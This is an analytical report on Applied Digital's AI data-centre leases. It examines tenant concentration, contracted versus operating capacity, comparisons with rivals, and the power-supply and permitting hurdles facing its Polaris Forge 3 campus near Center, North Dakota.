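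New Project Media's *ORIGINATION* reported that a single customer was negotiating for all three sites. Cummins didn't say so explicitly, but that is the natural reading of his answer, because he had mentioned only one hyperscaler in his prepared remarks.

The leases fit Cummins's description well. They total 810 MW and cover one campus in North Dakota and two in the South. He also said that the company would start building at least one new campus by the end of January, because he was confident of signing a customer other than the Polaris Forge 2 tenant. Delta Forge 1 broke ground that month, and its tenant turned out to be a new customer.

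The missing 90 MW may be at Delta Forge 2. Applied Digital's total utility power rose from about 1,670 MW to about 2,150 MW when it added that campus, which implies roughly 480 MW for a site with only 210 MW leased. At Polaris Forge 3's ratio of utility power to critical IT load, Delta Forge 2 could support about 335 MW of critical IT load.

In July Cummins said the company was negotiating expansions of about 100 MW and 150 MW with two existing investment-grade customers. It had only two such customers at the time, so one of them must have been this tenant. Another 100 MW at Delta Forge 2 would bring its three campuses to 910 MW, very close to the January figure, but the location is a guess because Cummins didn't say which campuses the company would expand.

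Even if the leases came out of one negotiation, the tenant wasn't committed to all three from the start. Cummins warned in January that the company might sign the sites one at a time, and added that "nothing is done until it's done". The tenant could have stopped after Delta Forge 1, so the second lease shows that it still wanted to go ahead. But it could hardly have learned much about its landlord in 27 days. The three leases are better evidence that the tenant judged Applied Digital favourably once than that it kept coming back because each campus went well.

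Another possible explanation for the short gap is that the tenant chose Polaris Forge 3 separately, soon after signing at Delta Forge 1. Cummins said it takes three months to a year to get through a hyperscaler's approval process and sign a master agreement, which sets the general terms for later orders. A further campus then takes much less time. The January talks make a separate decision less likely, because Applied Digital was already discussing sites in the Dakotas with what was probably the same company.

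### What the tenant had to go on

By 20 May Applied Digital had finished only one AI building, the first 100 MW at Polaris Forge 1, which it built for CoreWeave. Cummins said the company had delivered it on time and on budget. John Todaro, an analyst at Needham, said on the January call that he thought the company had finished early. Saidal Mohmand, the chief financial officer, said the building took two years and cost more than $1 billion.

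This record partly supports Cummins's claim. The building was running before he described the talks as advanced, and a prospective tenant could have visited it and asked how construction had gone. He also said the company had learned a lot from it and had since simplified its design and cut the number of suppliers. Good work at Ellendale may well be one reason a hyperscaler was willing to discuss 900 MW. But it doesn't explain why the tenant signed again in May, because Applied Digital hadn't finished any more AI buildings since April. The later handovers at Polaris Forge 1, in June and October, make the tenant's decision look better, but they came too late to influence any of the three leases.

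By May 2026, none of Applied Digital's AI tenants had signed a new lease after moving into a building. CoreWeave took its extra 150 MW in August 2025, two months before its first building opened. The Polaris Forge 2 tenant was still waiting for its campus. Operations at Delta Forge 1 were more than a year away, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Central Louisiana Secures $3.6 Billion Applied Digital AI Factory Campus*. A lease signed after the tenant had used Delta Forge 1 for a year would be much stronger evidence that it was satisfied.

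The tenant may also have had few alternatives. Cummins said in January that hyperscalers were competing aggressively for suitable sites and that demand wouldn't limit Applied Digital's growth. When sites are scarce, a hyperscaler may sign with a developer it considers good enough. The tenant also risks little of its own money by signing early, since rent starts only when a building is ready. If Applied Digital failed to finish a campus, the tenant would lose time and planned computing capacity, but the developer and its lenders would bear most of the construction losses.

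Still, other large companies have also vetted Applied Digital. Cummins said in January that the company had six target customers, CoreWeave and five investment-grade hyperscalers, and had completed the approval process with five of the six. By July he was describing it as an approved supplier to every major hyperscaler. This is evidence that several demanding buyers find the company acceptable, although only two of the investment-grade hyperscalers had signed leases by then.

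The three leases also make it harder for the company to maintain the record that helped it win them. Cummins said the main limit on growth was how much the company could build at once across several sites. Each campus has a core group of about 15 to 20 leaders, so five campuses need roughly 75 to 100. If too few of those leaders have built one of these data centres before, the experience from Ellendale may not carry over well to Louisiana.

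### Dependence on one customer

In January Cummins said he wanted to diversify "both in location and by customer". The company has done better on location than on customers. The three new campuses are in three states, so a single storm or hostile regulator is unlikely to affect them all, but they all depend on one tenant.

The table gives each tenant's share of contracted base-term rent, calculated from the company's totals. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

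| After the lease signed in | CoreWeave | Polaris Forge 2 tenant | Delta Forge 1 and Polaris Forge 3 tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 69% | 31% | none |
| April 2026 | 47% | 21% | 32% |
| May 2026 | 35% | 16% | 48% |
| June 2026 | 30% | 14% | 56% |

The April lease made the company less dependent on its largest customer, whose share fell from 69% to 47%. The next two leases raised the largest share to 56%, held by a different customer. This newer tenant's share of megawatts was similar, at 50% in May and 57% in June.

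The change still made the rent safer overall if Applied Digital's description of the newer tenant's credit is right, because that tenant would be much less likely to default than CoreWeave. After June, the newer tenant owed about $20.2 billion over its base terms, and CoreWeave owed $11 billion. If a default by either would cost Applied Digital the same fraction of the rent, the newer tenant's leases have the smaller expected loss as long as it is less than about 54% as likely to default as CoreWeave. The gap in default risk between a BB rating and a high investment-grade one is normally much wider than that.

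Supporters emphasise this improvement in credit quality. The April lease made Applied Digital's projects easier to finance and more credible to future tenants, according to Miami Herald's *Applied Digital adds $1B in market cap on announcement of lease*. Data Center Frontier's *300 MW Hyperscaler Lease Validates Applied Digital’s AI Infrastructure Financing Model* linked the lease to as much as $600 million of new funding. That link may be weaker than it sounds, because up to half of the money was for CoreWeave's third building and Applied Digital presented the loans as separate from the lease.

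Another protection is that the tenant may be unable to transfer its leases to a financially weaker company. Cummins said in January that customers could transfer their current contracts with Applied Digital only to a business with an equal or higher credit rating. That was before the Delta Forge 1 lease, but he also said terms were becoming more favourable to Applied Digital, so the later leases may well have the same restriction. The restriction wouldn't protect Applied Digital if the tenant's own rating fell.

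Besides default, Applied Digital faces the risk that the tenant won't renew. The base terms at all three campuses should end between mid-2042 and about 2043, so one company will decide within a short period whether to renew its leases on 810 MW. If that company no longer needed the space, Applied Digital would have to find new tenants for three large campuses at roughly the same time.

Applied Digital depends on this tenant far more than the tenant depends on it. The three leases would bring in about $1.35 billion a year, more than half of the rent Applied Digital had under contract after June. In January Cummins put hyperscalers' combined investment at more than $400 billion a year, roughly 300 times the rent from these leases. Applied Digital might not survive losing this tenant. The tenant could probably absorb the loss of Applied Digital as a supplier, though a late campus would be inconvenient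 because the tenant presumably has plans for the computers.

For now, Applied Digital's income depends more on CoreWeave than on the newer tenant. CoreWeave paid all the AI base rent the company received in the quarter to May 2026, and the newer tenant isn't due to start paying until mid-2027. If CoreWeave missed payments before then, the newer tenant's strong credit wouldn't replace the lost rent.

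The $5.4 billion lease of November 2026 could raise or lower tenant concentration, depending on who signed it. Faisal reported that Applied Digital described the customer only as a tier-one investment-grade hyperscaler, which leaves open whether it is an existing tenant. It may well be, because the lease resembles the 150 MW expansion that Cummins discussed in July, when he expected higher rents and possibly a longer term. If the customer is the Polaris Forge 3 tenant, that company now accounts for about 62% of contracted rent; otherwise its share has fallen to about 49%.

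### The tenant's identity

Applied Digital still didn't name the tenant in its July annual report. On the results call that month, Cummins referred to the tenant as "a single world-class customer".

If the tenant was one of the five investment-grade hyperscalers that Cummins said the company was targeting, excluding the Polaris Forge 2 tenant leaves four. He didn't name the five, but the obvious candidates are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Applied Digital's phrase "high investment-grade" fits Oracle less well than the others, because Oracle's credit rating has been towards the lower end of investment grade.

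Local evidence doesn't do much more to narrow down who will use the site at Boyce. Amazon and Meta have both agreed to make payments in place of property taxes on other Louisiana projects, according to the Natchitoches Parish Journal, but so has Hut 8, another data-centre developer. These agreements show only which companies are building elsewhere in the state.

Tenants want secrecy, especially before a deal closes, partly to hide their plans from competitors. Landowners may also ask for a higher price if they know one of the world's richest companies is interested, and a famous name can attract opposition before the permits are in place.

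The secrecy can extend to officials asked to help. In February 2026 the England Authority, the local economic development district, created a special subdistrict covering the Boyce site, which made it possible to offer tax arrangements and issue bonds for the project. The following month, Hennessy said he didn't know who the prospective tenant was.

The main drawback for shareholders is that they can't follow the company that owes most of the contracted rent. If one of the large hyperscalers announced a sharp cut in its data-centre spending, they wouldn't know whether it was Applied Digital's tenant.

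## What passing 1 GW of contracted capacity means

The Polaris Forge 3 lease, announced in May, raised Applied Digital's contracted capacity, meaning the critical IT load covered by signed leases, from 900 MW to 1,200 MW. At the time of the announcement, the company had one AI building in operation, with 100 MW. The contracted total is a reasonable measure of how much space tenants have agreed to rent, but a poor measure of how much computing the company's buildings can support today.

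### How the total adds up

The four campuses contribute 400, 200, 300 and 300 MW, and their base-term rents add up to $31 billion.

The table shows the totals after each lease and the capacity ready for tenants at the end of that month.

| Lease signed | Total contracted | Total base-term rent | In operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, May 2025 | 250 MW | about $7 billion | none |
| CoreWeave, August 2025 | 400 MW | about $11 billion | none |
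| Polaris Forge 2, October 2025 | 600 MW | about $16 billion | 100 MW |
| Delta Forge 1, April 2026 | 900 MW | about $23.5 billion | 100 MW |
| Polaris Forge 3, May 2026 | 1,200 MW | about $31 billion | 100 MW |
| Delta Forge 2, June 2026 | 1,410 MW | about $36 billion | 175 MW |
| 150 MW lease, November 2026 | 1,560 MW | more than $41 billion | 250 MW |

The company's contracted capacity was still about 1,410 MW at the end of August 2026 (Pawar, 2026, *Applied Digital Corporation Q1 FY2027 Earnings*). The 1,560 MW in the last row adds the November lease to that figure. The new rent total comes from Faisal.

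In May, Applied Digital also gave a larger figure of $73 billion, which assumes every tenant uses every renewal option. About $42 billion of that, or 58%, is rent that no tenant has yet agreed to pay. The same calculation after the November lease gives roughly $99 billion.

The contracted total excludes the 286 MW that Applied Digital runs for bitcoin miners, which in October 2026 was still more than the 250 MW it had ready for AI tenants. It also excludes a planned 350 MW campus in Odessa, Texas. ChronoScale, the cloud business that Applied Digital separated but still mostly owns, agreed in November to take half of that project, according to *Applied Digital*, a page in Baxtel's data-centre directory.

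### A milestone that depends on the measure

Applied Digital's contracted capacity passed 1 GW of critical IT load (the net figure) in May, a month after it passed 1 GW of utility power (the gross figure).

The May announcement gave a gross total of about 1,670 MW for the four campuses, including about 430 MW at Polaris Forge 3. The other three therefore had about 1,240 MW before the lease. Delta Forge 1 must need at least 300 MW of that, since its computers alone can use that much. That leaves at most 940 MW for the two older campuses, so the Delta Forge 1 lease in April must have taken the gross total past 1 GW.

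To its credit, Applied Digital chose the stricter measure for its milestone: critical IT load, which is what the tenant pays for. This is harder to inflate than the gross total, which a developer can raise by securing a larger grid connection than its leases require. With the June lease, for example, Applied Digital's utility power rose by 29%, to about 2.15 GW according to the stock-news site AskFuzz, while its leased capacity grew by 17.5%.

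The ratio of gross to net capacity also varies by site. In May it was about 1.43 at Polaris Forge 3 and averaged about 1.38 at the other three campuses. A net figure estimated from the gross one could therefore easily be wrong by tens of megawatts.

### From a site on offer to a working building

News about data centres often treats capacity as one quantity, when a megawatt can be at any of several stages:

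- **Marketed:** the developer has a site with power, or expects to, and is looking for a tenant.
- **Leased:** a tenant has signed, whether or not there is a building.
- **Under construction:** work has begun, whether or not there is a tenant.
- **Ready for service:** the tenant can install its computers, and rent can begin.

In May the company was marketing more than 1.7 GW of utility power on top of its leases. At the four campuses' average ratio of critical IT load to utility power, this would support about 1,220 MW of critical IT load, so leasing all of it would roughly double the company's contracted capacity.

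The marketed figure is also the least certain of the four. It was still 1.7 GW in Applied Digital's July results, although the company had signed the Delta Forge 2 lease in the meantime. The company may have added sites to replace the one it leased, or it may not update the figure very precisely. Baxtel reports that in October it announced access to up to 1 GW of "potential" power in Finland, which is much less firm than a lease. The project is its first outside the United States, and the first part of the power would be available from 2028.

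Leasing the marketed power also requires hyperscalers to keep spending. In November, Jeffrey Buchbinder, chief equity strategist at the brokerage LPL Financial, cited estimates that the six largest US hyperscalers would have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, meaning they would spend more cash than their businesses bring in. He also expected political opposition to slow data-centre construction, though probably not until 2028. Prior (2026) reports both points in *Applied Digital's (NASDAQ: APLD) $41 Billion Lease Portfolio*. The November lease is some evidence of continued demand, since the tenant agreed to a higher rent per megawatt than in the earlier leases.

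Construction can run ahead of leasing. According to Applied Digital's April results, it had about 1,000 MW in operation or under construction when tenants had leased only 600 MW. By July both figures were about 1.4 GW. Applied Digital described that 1.4 GW as "already under construction", but 175 MW of the 1,410 MW under lease was already finished, which left only 1,235 MW. Either the company included its finished buildings or it was also building some capacity that no one had leased.

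"Under construction" can describe anything from a cleared field to a building that needs only final tests. In July, Applied Digital counted both Polaris Forge 2 and Delta Forge 2 as under construction, though Polaris Forge 2 should begin operating by the end of 2026, according to Baxtel, and Delta Forge 2 not until the first half of 2028.

The ready-for-service stage matters most for income. In early April 2026, 100 MW of the 600 MW under lease was operating, or 17%. The share fell to 8% after the Polaris Forge 3 lease. Applied Digital has since opened another 150 MW but also signed more leases, so the share in late November was 16%. Between early April and late November, the leased capacity it still had to deliver rose from 500 MW to about 1,310 MW.

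A developer that signs tenants before it builds will always have a large backlog, and signing them first is safer than building first and hoping for tenants later. But the backlog means that most of the gigawatt is exposed to construction problems.

### When the gigawatt might be running

Applied Digital's quarterly filing of 7 October 2026 gives a way to estimate this, because it shows when tenants are due to pay. Prior reports the schedule, which doesn't include the November lease:

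| Period | Minimum rent due |
|---|---|
| September 2026 to May 2027 | $468 million |
| June 2027 to May 2028 | $1.58 billion |
| June 2028 to May 2029 | $2.36 billion |
| After May 2031 | $26.6 billion |
| All years | $35.7 billion |

The buildings that were open by October account for most of the rent due by May 2027. If they all earn the same rent per megawatt as the first one at Ellendale, 175 MW in September and 250 MW from October to May would bring in about $320 million. The other $150 million or so, nearly a third of the total, must come from buildings that weren't yet open in October, so it depends on construction finishing in time.

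By the year to May 2029, tenants should be paying full rent on nearly all of the 1,410 MW. Rent in the previous year is 67% as high, which suggests that tenants will be paying for an average of about 940 MW. Since that amount should rise during the year, the company would pass 1,000 MW in operation around the end of 2027, some 19 months after it announced 1 GW of contracted capacity. This rough estimate assumes that rent per megawatt is similar everywhere and that there are no delays.

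Management's target of opening more than 600 MW in about a year points to a similar date, since it would take the total to at least 850 MW by autumn 2027.

Applied Digital shows some evidence of working at the necessary pace. Its capital expenditure (spending on buildings, equipment and other long-lived assets) was about $2.07 billion in the quarter to 31 August, according to 24/7 Wall St. Polaris Forge 2 was expected to cost $15 million per megawatt, and Delta Forge 2 should cost about the same, based on Baxtel's figure of $3.2 billion for 210 MW. At that cost, the company spent enough in the quarter to build nearly 140 MW. Spending at the same rate for a year would be enough for about 550 MW, which is close to the target, though it wouldn't guarantee that the buildings open on schedule.

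### What 300 MW can run

Computers at an AI data centre sit in racks, metal cabinets a little larger than a household fridge. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack with 72 GPUs, draws roughly 135 kilowatts at full load. A rough count for Polaris Forge 3 goes like this:

- The campus has 300 MW, or 300,000 kilowatts, for the tenant's equipment.
- Suppose 15% of that goes to storage, network switches and ordinary servers. That leaves 255,000 kilowatts for AI racks.
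- At 135 kilowatts each, this is enough for about 1,900 racks.
- With 72 GPUs per rack, the campus could run about 136,000 GPUs.

The 15% is an assumption. If the AI racks could use all the power, there would be room for about 160,000 GPUs.

Baxtel reports that the building Applied Digital completed at Ellendale in October contains data halls of 25 MW each. Polaris Forge 3 would need twelve halls of that size, each with nearly 160 of these racks. One rack uses as much electricity as about 110 average American homes, at 1.2 kilowatts per home. With cooling and other overhead, the whole campus might use about 354 MW at full load, as much as 295,000 homes.

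The campus will probably open with a different number of GPUs, because newer racks tend to draw more power. If a future rack drew 200 kilowatts and still held 72 GPUs, the campus could run only about 92,000 GPUs. It might well do more computing in total, since each GPU would probably be faster. A hyperscaler might also use chips of its own design, as Google and Amazon do, and a count of Nvidia GPUs would then be a poor measure of the site's computing power.

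Developers sell megawatts rather than space for a certain number of chips because the tenant will probably replace its computers several times in 15 years, while the power supply should stay at 300 MW. Contracted capacity therefore measures electricity, and two campuses with the same number of megawatts can do very different amounts of computing.

### How the total compares with rivals

Several other companies that started in cryptocurrency have also moved into AI data centres. The fairest comparison is of critical IT load under contract on the same date. At the end of 2025, Applied Digital had 600 MW. Galaxy had leased 526 MW to CoreWeave at its Helios campus in Texas, and TeraWulf had contracts for just over 510 MW. IREN's contract with Microsoft covered 200 MW.

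So Applied Digital was only slightly ahead of Galaxy and TeraWulf then. Its total has since grown quickly, to 2.6 times what it was, but that doesn't establish that it has widened its lead, because its rivals have been signing leases too. On 1 December 2026, for example, Hut 8 (2026) announced an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease with a developer of frontier AI models.

Comparing one company's gross capacity with another's net capacity can reverse their ranking. Galaxy has leased 526 MW at Helios, about 12% less than Applied Digital's net figure, and that capacity comes with 800 MW of utility power. Comparing the 800 MW with Applied Digital's net figure would make Galaxy's leased capacity look a third larger than Applied Digital's.

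Comparing leases by total value can also mislead, because they run for different lengths of time. Hut 8 will collect $7.2 billion over 18 years, an average of $400 million a year, while Applied Digital will collect $7.5 billion over 15 years at Polaris Forge 3, an average of $500 million a year. If Hut 8's tenant pays the same rent per megawatt as Applied Digital's November tenant, Hut 8's lease covers about 200 MW.

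IREN's contract differs even more. It is worth about $9.7 billion over five years, or nearly $10 million per megawatt per year, almost six times the rent at Polaris Forge 3. The rate is higher mainly because IREN supplies the GPUs as well as the building, so each megawatt also costs IREN far more to provide than it costs Applied Digital.

### Four campuses and one large one

A gigawatt of leases is different from a gigawatt data centre. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the research group Epoch AI estimated in September that the largest AI data centre in operation was Colossus 2, with 946 MW of IT power. IT power is close to Applied Digital's measure, since both count the power available to the computers.

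In May, Applied Digital's contracted total was about 27% larger than Colossus 2 is now, but it was spread over four sites. Its largest campus, Polaris Forge 1, had 250 MW in October and will have 400 MW when finished. Polaris Forge 3 will be about a third the size of Colossus 2.

The difference matters most for training large AI models. A training run divides the work among many thousands of chips, which must repeatedly combine their results before they can continue. Chips in the same building can do this over very fast, short connections. North Dakota and central Louisiana are about 1,700 kilometres apart, and light in an optical fibre takes at least 17 milliseconds to make the round trip. Across a campus 1.5 kilometres wide, a round trip takes about 15 microseconds, or a thousandth of the time. Long-distance links also usually carry much less data than connections inside a building, which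 can be a bigger obstacle than the delay.

Distance makes this kind of training harder, but not impossible. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across more than one data centre in 2023, and engineers can reduce the effect of distance by having each site work longer before sharing its results. Keeping the computers on a single site matters much less for inference, the other intended use of Polaris Forge 3, because different buildings can answer different users' requests.

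The more basic obstacle is that the four campuses have three different tenants: CoreWeave, the unnamed hyperscaler, and the tenant at Polaris Forge 2, which is Oracle according to the local electricity cooperative and local press reports cited by Baxtel. These companies have no obvious reason to run their computers as one system, and Applied Digital couldn't do it for them because it owns only the buildings.

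The unnamed hyperscaler could try to link its own campuses, but its three leases total only 810 MW, or 960 MW if it also signed the November lease. No single customer has therefore leased a gigawatt from Applied Digital so far.

Polaris Forge 2, an existing site, might eventually grow to 1 GW if Applied Digital can secure more power, CRN reported in October 2025, before the tenant there had signed. Under the terms the two companies were then discussing, the tenant would have the first right to lease all of that capacity.

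## Whether the campus will have power by August 2027

To open on schedule, Polaris Forge 3 needs a grid connection that didn't exist when Applied Digital signed the lease. The electrical work for the initial opening is fairly small, because a high-voltage line already runs along the edge of the site. Permission for the local utility to serve the campus is less certain, because the state regulator must approve it and a group of rural cooperatives has said it will object. Some of the equipment meant to make the supply more reliable isn't due until 2029, after the tenant should have taken over the whole campus.

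### The site near Center

Applied Digital didn't name the site when it announced the lease. On 22 June, Montana-Dakota Utilities (2026) said it had agreed to supply power to Polaris Forge 3, near Center in Oliver County, North Dakota. Montana-Dakota is a shareholder-owned power company in Bismarck that already supplies Applied Digital's campus at Ellendale.

People in the county had known about the plan for months. In *Oliver County*, a petition started on 21 February, residents wrote that a contract was pending for a large Applied Digital development between Center and Hannover. The company held a public meeting in Center in March, according to Minot Daily News' *Data center developer invests east, looks west* (2026), and afterward said only that it was monitoring opportunities in the area.

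The location suits a company that puts power first. Oliver County has coal-fired power stations and wind farms, and two of Montana-Dakota's transmission lines already reach the property, a 345-kilovolt (kV) line along the north side and a 115 kV line at the southwest corner. Higher-voltage lines can carry much more power, and only the 345 kV line could supply the whole campus.

### The agreement of 17 June

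Applied Digital's subsidiary APLD BIS-01 signed the electric service agreement with Montana-Dakota four weeks after Applied Digital announced the lease. Applied Digital had therefore promised a tenant 300 MW before it had a final contract for the electricity. This was probably less risky than it looks, since Applied Digital and Montana-Dakota must have been negotiating for some time and had worked together at Ellendale.

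The agreement covers up to 430 MW for two buildings. It runs for 15 years from the start of service or from 28 August 2027, whichever is later, which suggests that "August 2027" means the end of the month. Montana-Dakota Utilities' *Approval of an Electric Service Agreement* (2026), the public copy filed with the regulator, lists several conditions that must be met before the utility has to supply any power:

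- The North Dakota Public Service Commission, which regulates shareholder-owned utilities, must approve the agreement and waive a rule so that it can last 15 years.
- The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which runs the grid across much of the central United States, must approve a study of the new demand.
- The commission must grant a certificate of public convenience and necessity, its permission for a utility to serve a given customer or place.
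- Montana-Dakota must finish enough of the new equipment to deliver power.
- Federal energy regulators must give any approvals that Montana-Dakota considers necessary.

Two more conditions are blacked out. MISO has approved the study, and it shared the results on 7 July.

If the conditions are still unmet on 31 July 2028, either side can end the power agreement with 30 days' notice. The agreement could therefore remain in force through a delay of about eleven months. The lease may allow less delay, but its deadlines aren't public. If the commission refused an approval, the two companies would have to meet within ten business days to discuss an appeal, but Montana-Dakota wouldn't have to join one.

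The power agreement also might not cover a renewed lease. The tenant alone can renew the lease for five more years, but extending the power agreement requires the consent of both Applied Digital and Montana-Dakota, plus the commission's approval. A utility would have little reason to drop a customer this large, but it could ask for a higher price.

Once service begins, Montana-Dakota can cut the campus's power when MISO declares an emergency or calls on customers that have agreed to reduce their demand, or when there is a local emergency. It can't do so just because electricity is expensive or a line is congested. The agreement sets no yearly limit on the number or length of these cuts. The campus can keep running on its own generators during a cut, as long as it lowers what it takes from the grid to an agreed level. North Dakota's governor signed a law at Ellendale to streamline the siting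 of on-site backup power, according to the North Dakota Governor's Office.

Applied Digital's own finances are a less obvious risk. If the company missed a payment for generating capacity (the charge for keeping enough power stations available), Montana-Dakota could end the agreement 15 days after giving notice. Even a tenant with excellent credit could then lose its grid supply. This would probably happen only if Applied Digital's finances had collapsed, because the tenant or the lenders would have a strong reason to pay on its behalf.

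### What has to be built first

Montana-Dakota Utilities' *Application for Permanent Authority* (2026) includes testimony from Darcy Neigum, the utility's vice president of energy supply, that divides the work into two stages:

| Work | When |
|---|---|
| New 345 kV switching station on or near the site | before first service |
| Changes to the automatic protection scheme on the existing line | before first service |
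| About 15 miles of new 345 kV line to the Nelson Lake substation | 2029 |
| Additions at Nelson Lake to connect the new line | 2029 |
| Upgrades to the existing 345 kV line | 2029 |

The switching station, a yard of circuit breakers that joins power lines and can isolate one that fails, would stand only about 1,000 feet from the existing line. The protection scheme is a set of automatic controls that take preset steps when part of the network fails, such as disconnecting a generator before the remaining lines overload. A new 430 MW customer changes how power flows along the line, so the scheme's old settings may no longer be right.

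The Harwood project, a substation and about a mile of high-voltage line that supplies Polaris Forge 2, gives a rough idea of how long the first stage could take. In March its backers expected to start work in April and finish by September. If the Center station also took five or six months, work could start as late as February 2027 and still finish by August. Equipment could be harder to get than labour, since utilities can wait years for large breakers and transformers. Neigum gave a completion year for the second stage but no date for the switching station.

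The two projects are easy to confuse because both are priced at $110 million. The commission approved the Harwood project in April, according to *Power project for AI data center gets North Dakota agency approval* (Beach, 2026). That project belongs to a different utility, the Minnkota Power Cooperative, on the other side of the state. At Center, the $110 million is Montana-Dakota's estimate for both stages of the work, and the utility will charge all of it to Applied Digital.

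The timing of the second stage might leave a full campus dependent on a single line and its own generators for some months. Applied Digital plans to hand over the last of the campus in the second half of 2028, but the new line won't be ready until 2029. Montana-Dakota Utilities' *Application for Temporary Authority Permit* (2026) describes this line as "required for redundancy", meaning that it would keep the campus supplied if the other line failed.

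It is also unclear how much power the campus can draw before 2029. Neigum said the first-stage equipment was enough for "initial permanent service", which could mean the full 430 MW or only what the first building needs. The maximum in the agreement depends on the availability of the utility's facilities. A temporary limit might do little harm, because a tenant takes months to install its computers and wouldn't need full power at first. But it could become a problem if the new line were late. A 15-mile line across other people's land is more likely to be delayed than a station beside an existing line.

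Applied Digital also asked for up to 8 MW for construction and testing, starting in July 2026. Montana-Dakota plans to supply it from the 115 kV line through a temporary substation, at a cost to Applied Digital of about $1.28 million. This temporary service needs its own certificate, which Roughrider Electric, one of the cooperatives, said it would also oppose. In a separate *Application for Permanent Authority* (2026), Montana-Dakota Utilities argued that it was unclear how Roughrider could supply the builders in time to avoid a delay. Contractors can often use diesel generators instead, so denial of the certificate would probably raise costs more than it would delay the opening.

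### The cooperatives' objection

Roughrider and Montana-Dakota both serve the countryside around Center. Roughrider is a rural electric cooperative, a utility owned by its customers, and buys its power from a larger cooperative, Basin Electric. Where a cooperative and a shareholder-owned utility like Montana-Dakota serve the same area, the commission decides whether the shareholder-owned utility may take a new customer.

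On 30 June the commission wrote to the cooperatives to ask whether they would protest (Schmaltz, 2026, *Request for Temporary Authority Permit*). By late July the Innovative Energy Alliance Cooperative, a group that includes Roughrider and three others, had written that it would (Beach, 2026, *North Dakota utility regulators take up MDU rate increase, data center cases*). Written objections were due by 7 September, and an objection could lead to a hearing. It isn't clear whether the cooperatives filed one or whether the commission has ruled.

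The commission weighs ten factors. The middle column below gives Neigum's testimony for Montana-Dakota. The cooperatives' letter only announced a protest, so the last column lists arguments they could reasonably make.

| Factor | Montana-Dakota's case | What the cooperatives could argue |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's preference | Applied Digital asked for Montana-Dakota | It may never have asked Roughrider for an offer |
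| Suppliers in the area | Both | Both |
| Lines within two miles | Its 345 kV and 115 kV lines reach the site | Roughrider has local lines nearby, though small ones |
| Customers within two miles | None | Roughrider already serves customers there |
| Reliability | No figures for Roughrider | No evidence that Roughrider is worse |
| Cost of service | It has the only line large enough, and Applied Digital pays for upgrades | Applied Digital could pay for a cooperative's upgrades too |
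| Orderly development | Using an existing line means less building | A large load in its area could help Roughrider pay for its own network |
| Wasteful duplication | None, because the line is already there | Montana-Dakota must still build 15 miles of new line |
| Likely to join a town | Not likely | No clear advantage |
| Interference with the other supplier | None | Roughrider may dispute this |

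Montana-Dakota's best argument is that Basin Electric's nearest suitable line is about three miles away and, according to Neigum, could carry only part of the load. Roughrider would also have to begin its own grid study, which would rank behind Montana-Dakota's in MISO's queue. The cooperatives' clearest advantage is that Roughrider already has customers within two miles and Montana-Dakota has none, but those customers are small and the lines serving them couldn't supply a data centre.

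This evidence comes from one side, and Neigum was less sure of some points than others. He said he believed Roughrider couldn't match the terms but didn't know for certain. A detailed plan from Basin Electric could weaken much of his case.

The cooperatives have good reason to work hard for this customer. Paul Matthys, who runs the cooperative that will supply the Harwood campus, said the campus would roughly double the cooperative's peak demand, and that cooperatives need new customers to help pay for ageing equipment. Harwood needs about 280 MW, and the Center campus would need about 50% more.

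An earlier dispute, with facts similar to those at Center, favours Montana-Dakota. Another cooperative, Dakota Valley, opposed Montana-Dakota's plan to serve Applied Digital's first site near Ellendale. The North Dakota Public Service Commission's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law and Order* (2023) dealt with that protest. In the same dispute, the commission noted that the customer preferred Montana-Dakota and that the utility owned a 345 kV substation next door. Montana-Dakota supplies Ellendale today, so it seems to have won.

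Even a weak protest could take time to resolve. The certificate for an Ellendale expansion that nobody opposed still took just over five months, from August 2024 to February 2025 (North Dakota Public Service Commission, *Order*, 2025). The first Ellendale power agreement took nearly eight months (North Dakota Public Service Commission, *Order*, 2024). Montana-Dakota filed the Center agreement on 26 June 2026 and the full certificate application on 17 July. At the same pace, the commission would decide on the certificate in late December and on the agreement by mid-February 2027.

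A hearing could push those dates into the spring. That would leave little time to build the switching station unless Montana-Dakota started before the ruling, which is possible because it asked in June for temporary authority to extend service to the site. If the ruling favored the cooperatives, Roughrider would have to finish a study, then plan and build a connection from farther away, and an opening in August 2027 would be very unlikely.

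### The county's permission

North Dakota leaves local governments to decide where data centres go. Developers need permits only from bodies such as townships and county commissions, and they don't need a formal environmental review, according to North Dakota Monitor's *Data center dilemma* (2026). State legislator Anna Novak tried to change this with a bill that would have required developers themselves to obtain a certificate of public convenience and necessity. Applied Digital and several cooperatives opposed the bill, and the legislature approved a study of large power users instead.

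Applied Digital could not count on local approval in Oliver County. A February petition called for a six-month halt so that the county could write rules. The petitioners accepted that landowners had a right to sell, but objected to the noise, truck traffic, light and permanent loss of farmland. The petition has drawn 918 signatures, though people can sign such petitions from anywhere. In March, the day after Applied Digital's meeting in Center, the county commission voted for a 180-day moratorium, though some residents wanted three years.

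*North Dakota Moratoria*, an online record of such votes, dates the moratorium to 13 March and notes that the county could extend it. Without an extension, it would have ended on 9 September. An earlier moratorium in the county expired around August 2025 without producing final rules.

The county's halt should therefore still have been in force when Applied Digital signed its lease and asked for construction power from July. The county may have lifted it early, as some others in the region did, or made an exception. The 1.4 GW that the company counted as under construction in July probably included Polaris Forge 3. KFGO's *Officials tout population growth, larger tax base, other benefits of data centers* (2026) reported that on 9 September Dave Nehring, the company's director of local and regional affairs, spoke of "what we're building west of Center". Both statements suggest that work had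 begun, but neither shows that the county had issued every permit.

Nehring's main argument to local people is tax revenue. He expects Applied Digital to pay more than $25 million a year in property tax across North Dakota by 2028 or 2029, which would make it the state's largest property taxpayer. Ellendale's mayor said the extra revenue lets the city freeze utility rates. Center may not gain in the same way. Ellendale annexed its campus, but Montana-Dakota thinks it unlikely that any town will annex the new one, so most of the money would probably go to the county and other local bodies.

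Evidence from elsewhere is mixed on how much resistance to expect. *Data center opposition meets ND transparency debate* (Minot Daily News, 2026) cites a Heatmap News survey which found that 75% of Americans would oppose a data centre in their community. But *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that in November voters in Harwood rejected stricter reviews of large projects by 325 to 105. Harwood's mayor warned against treating the vote as a simple referendum on data centres, and the measure wouldn't have affected the campus already there.

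### What other customers might pay

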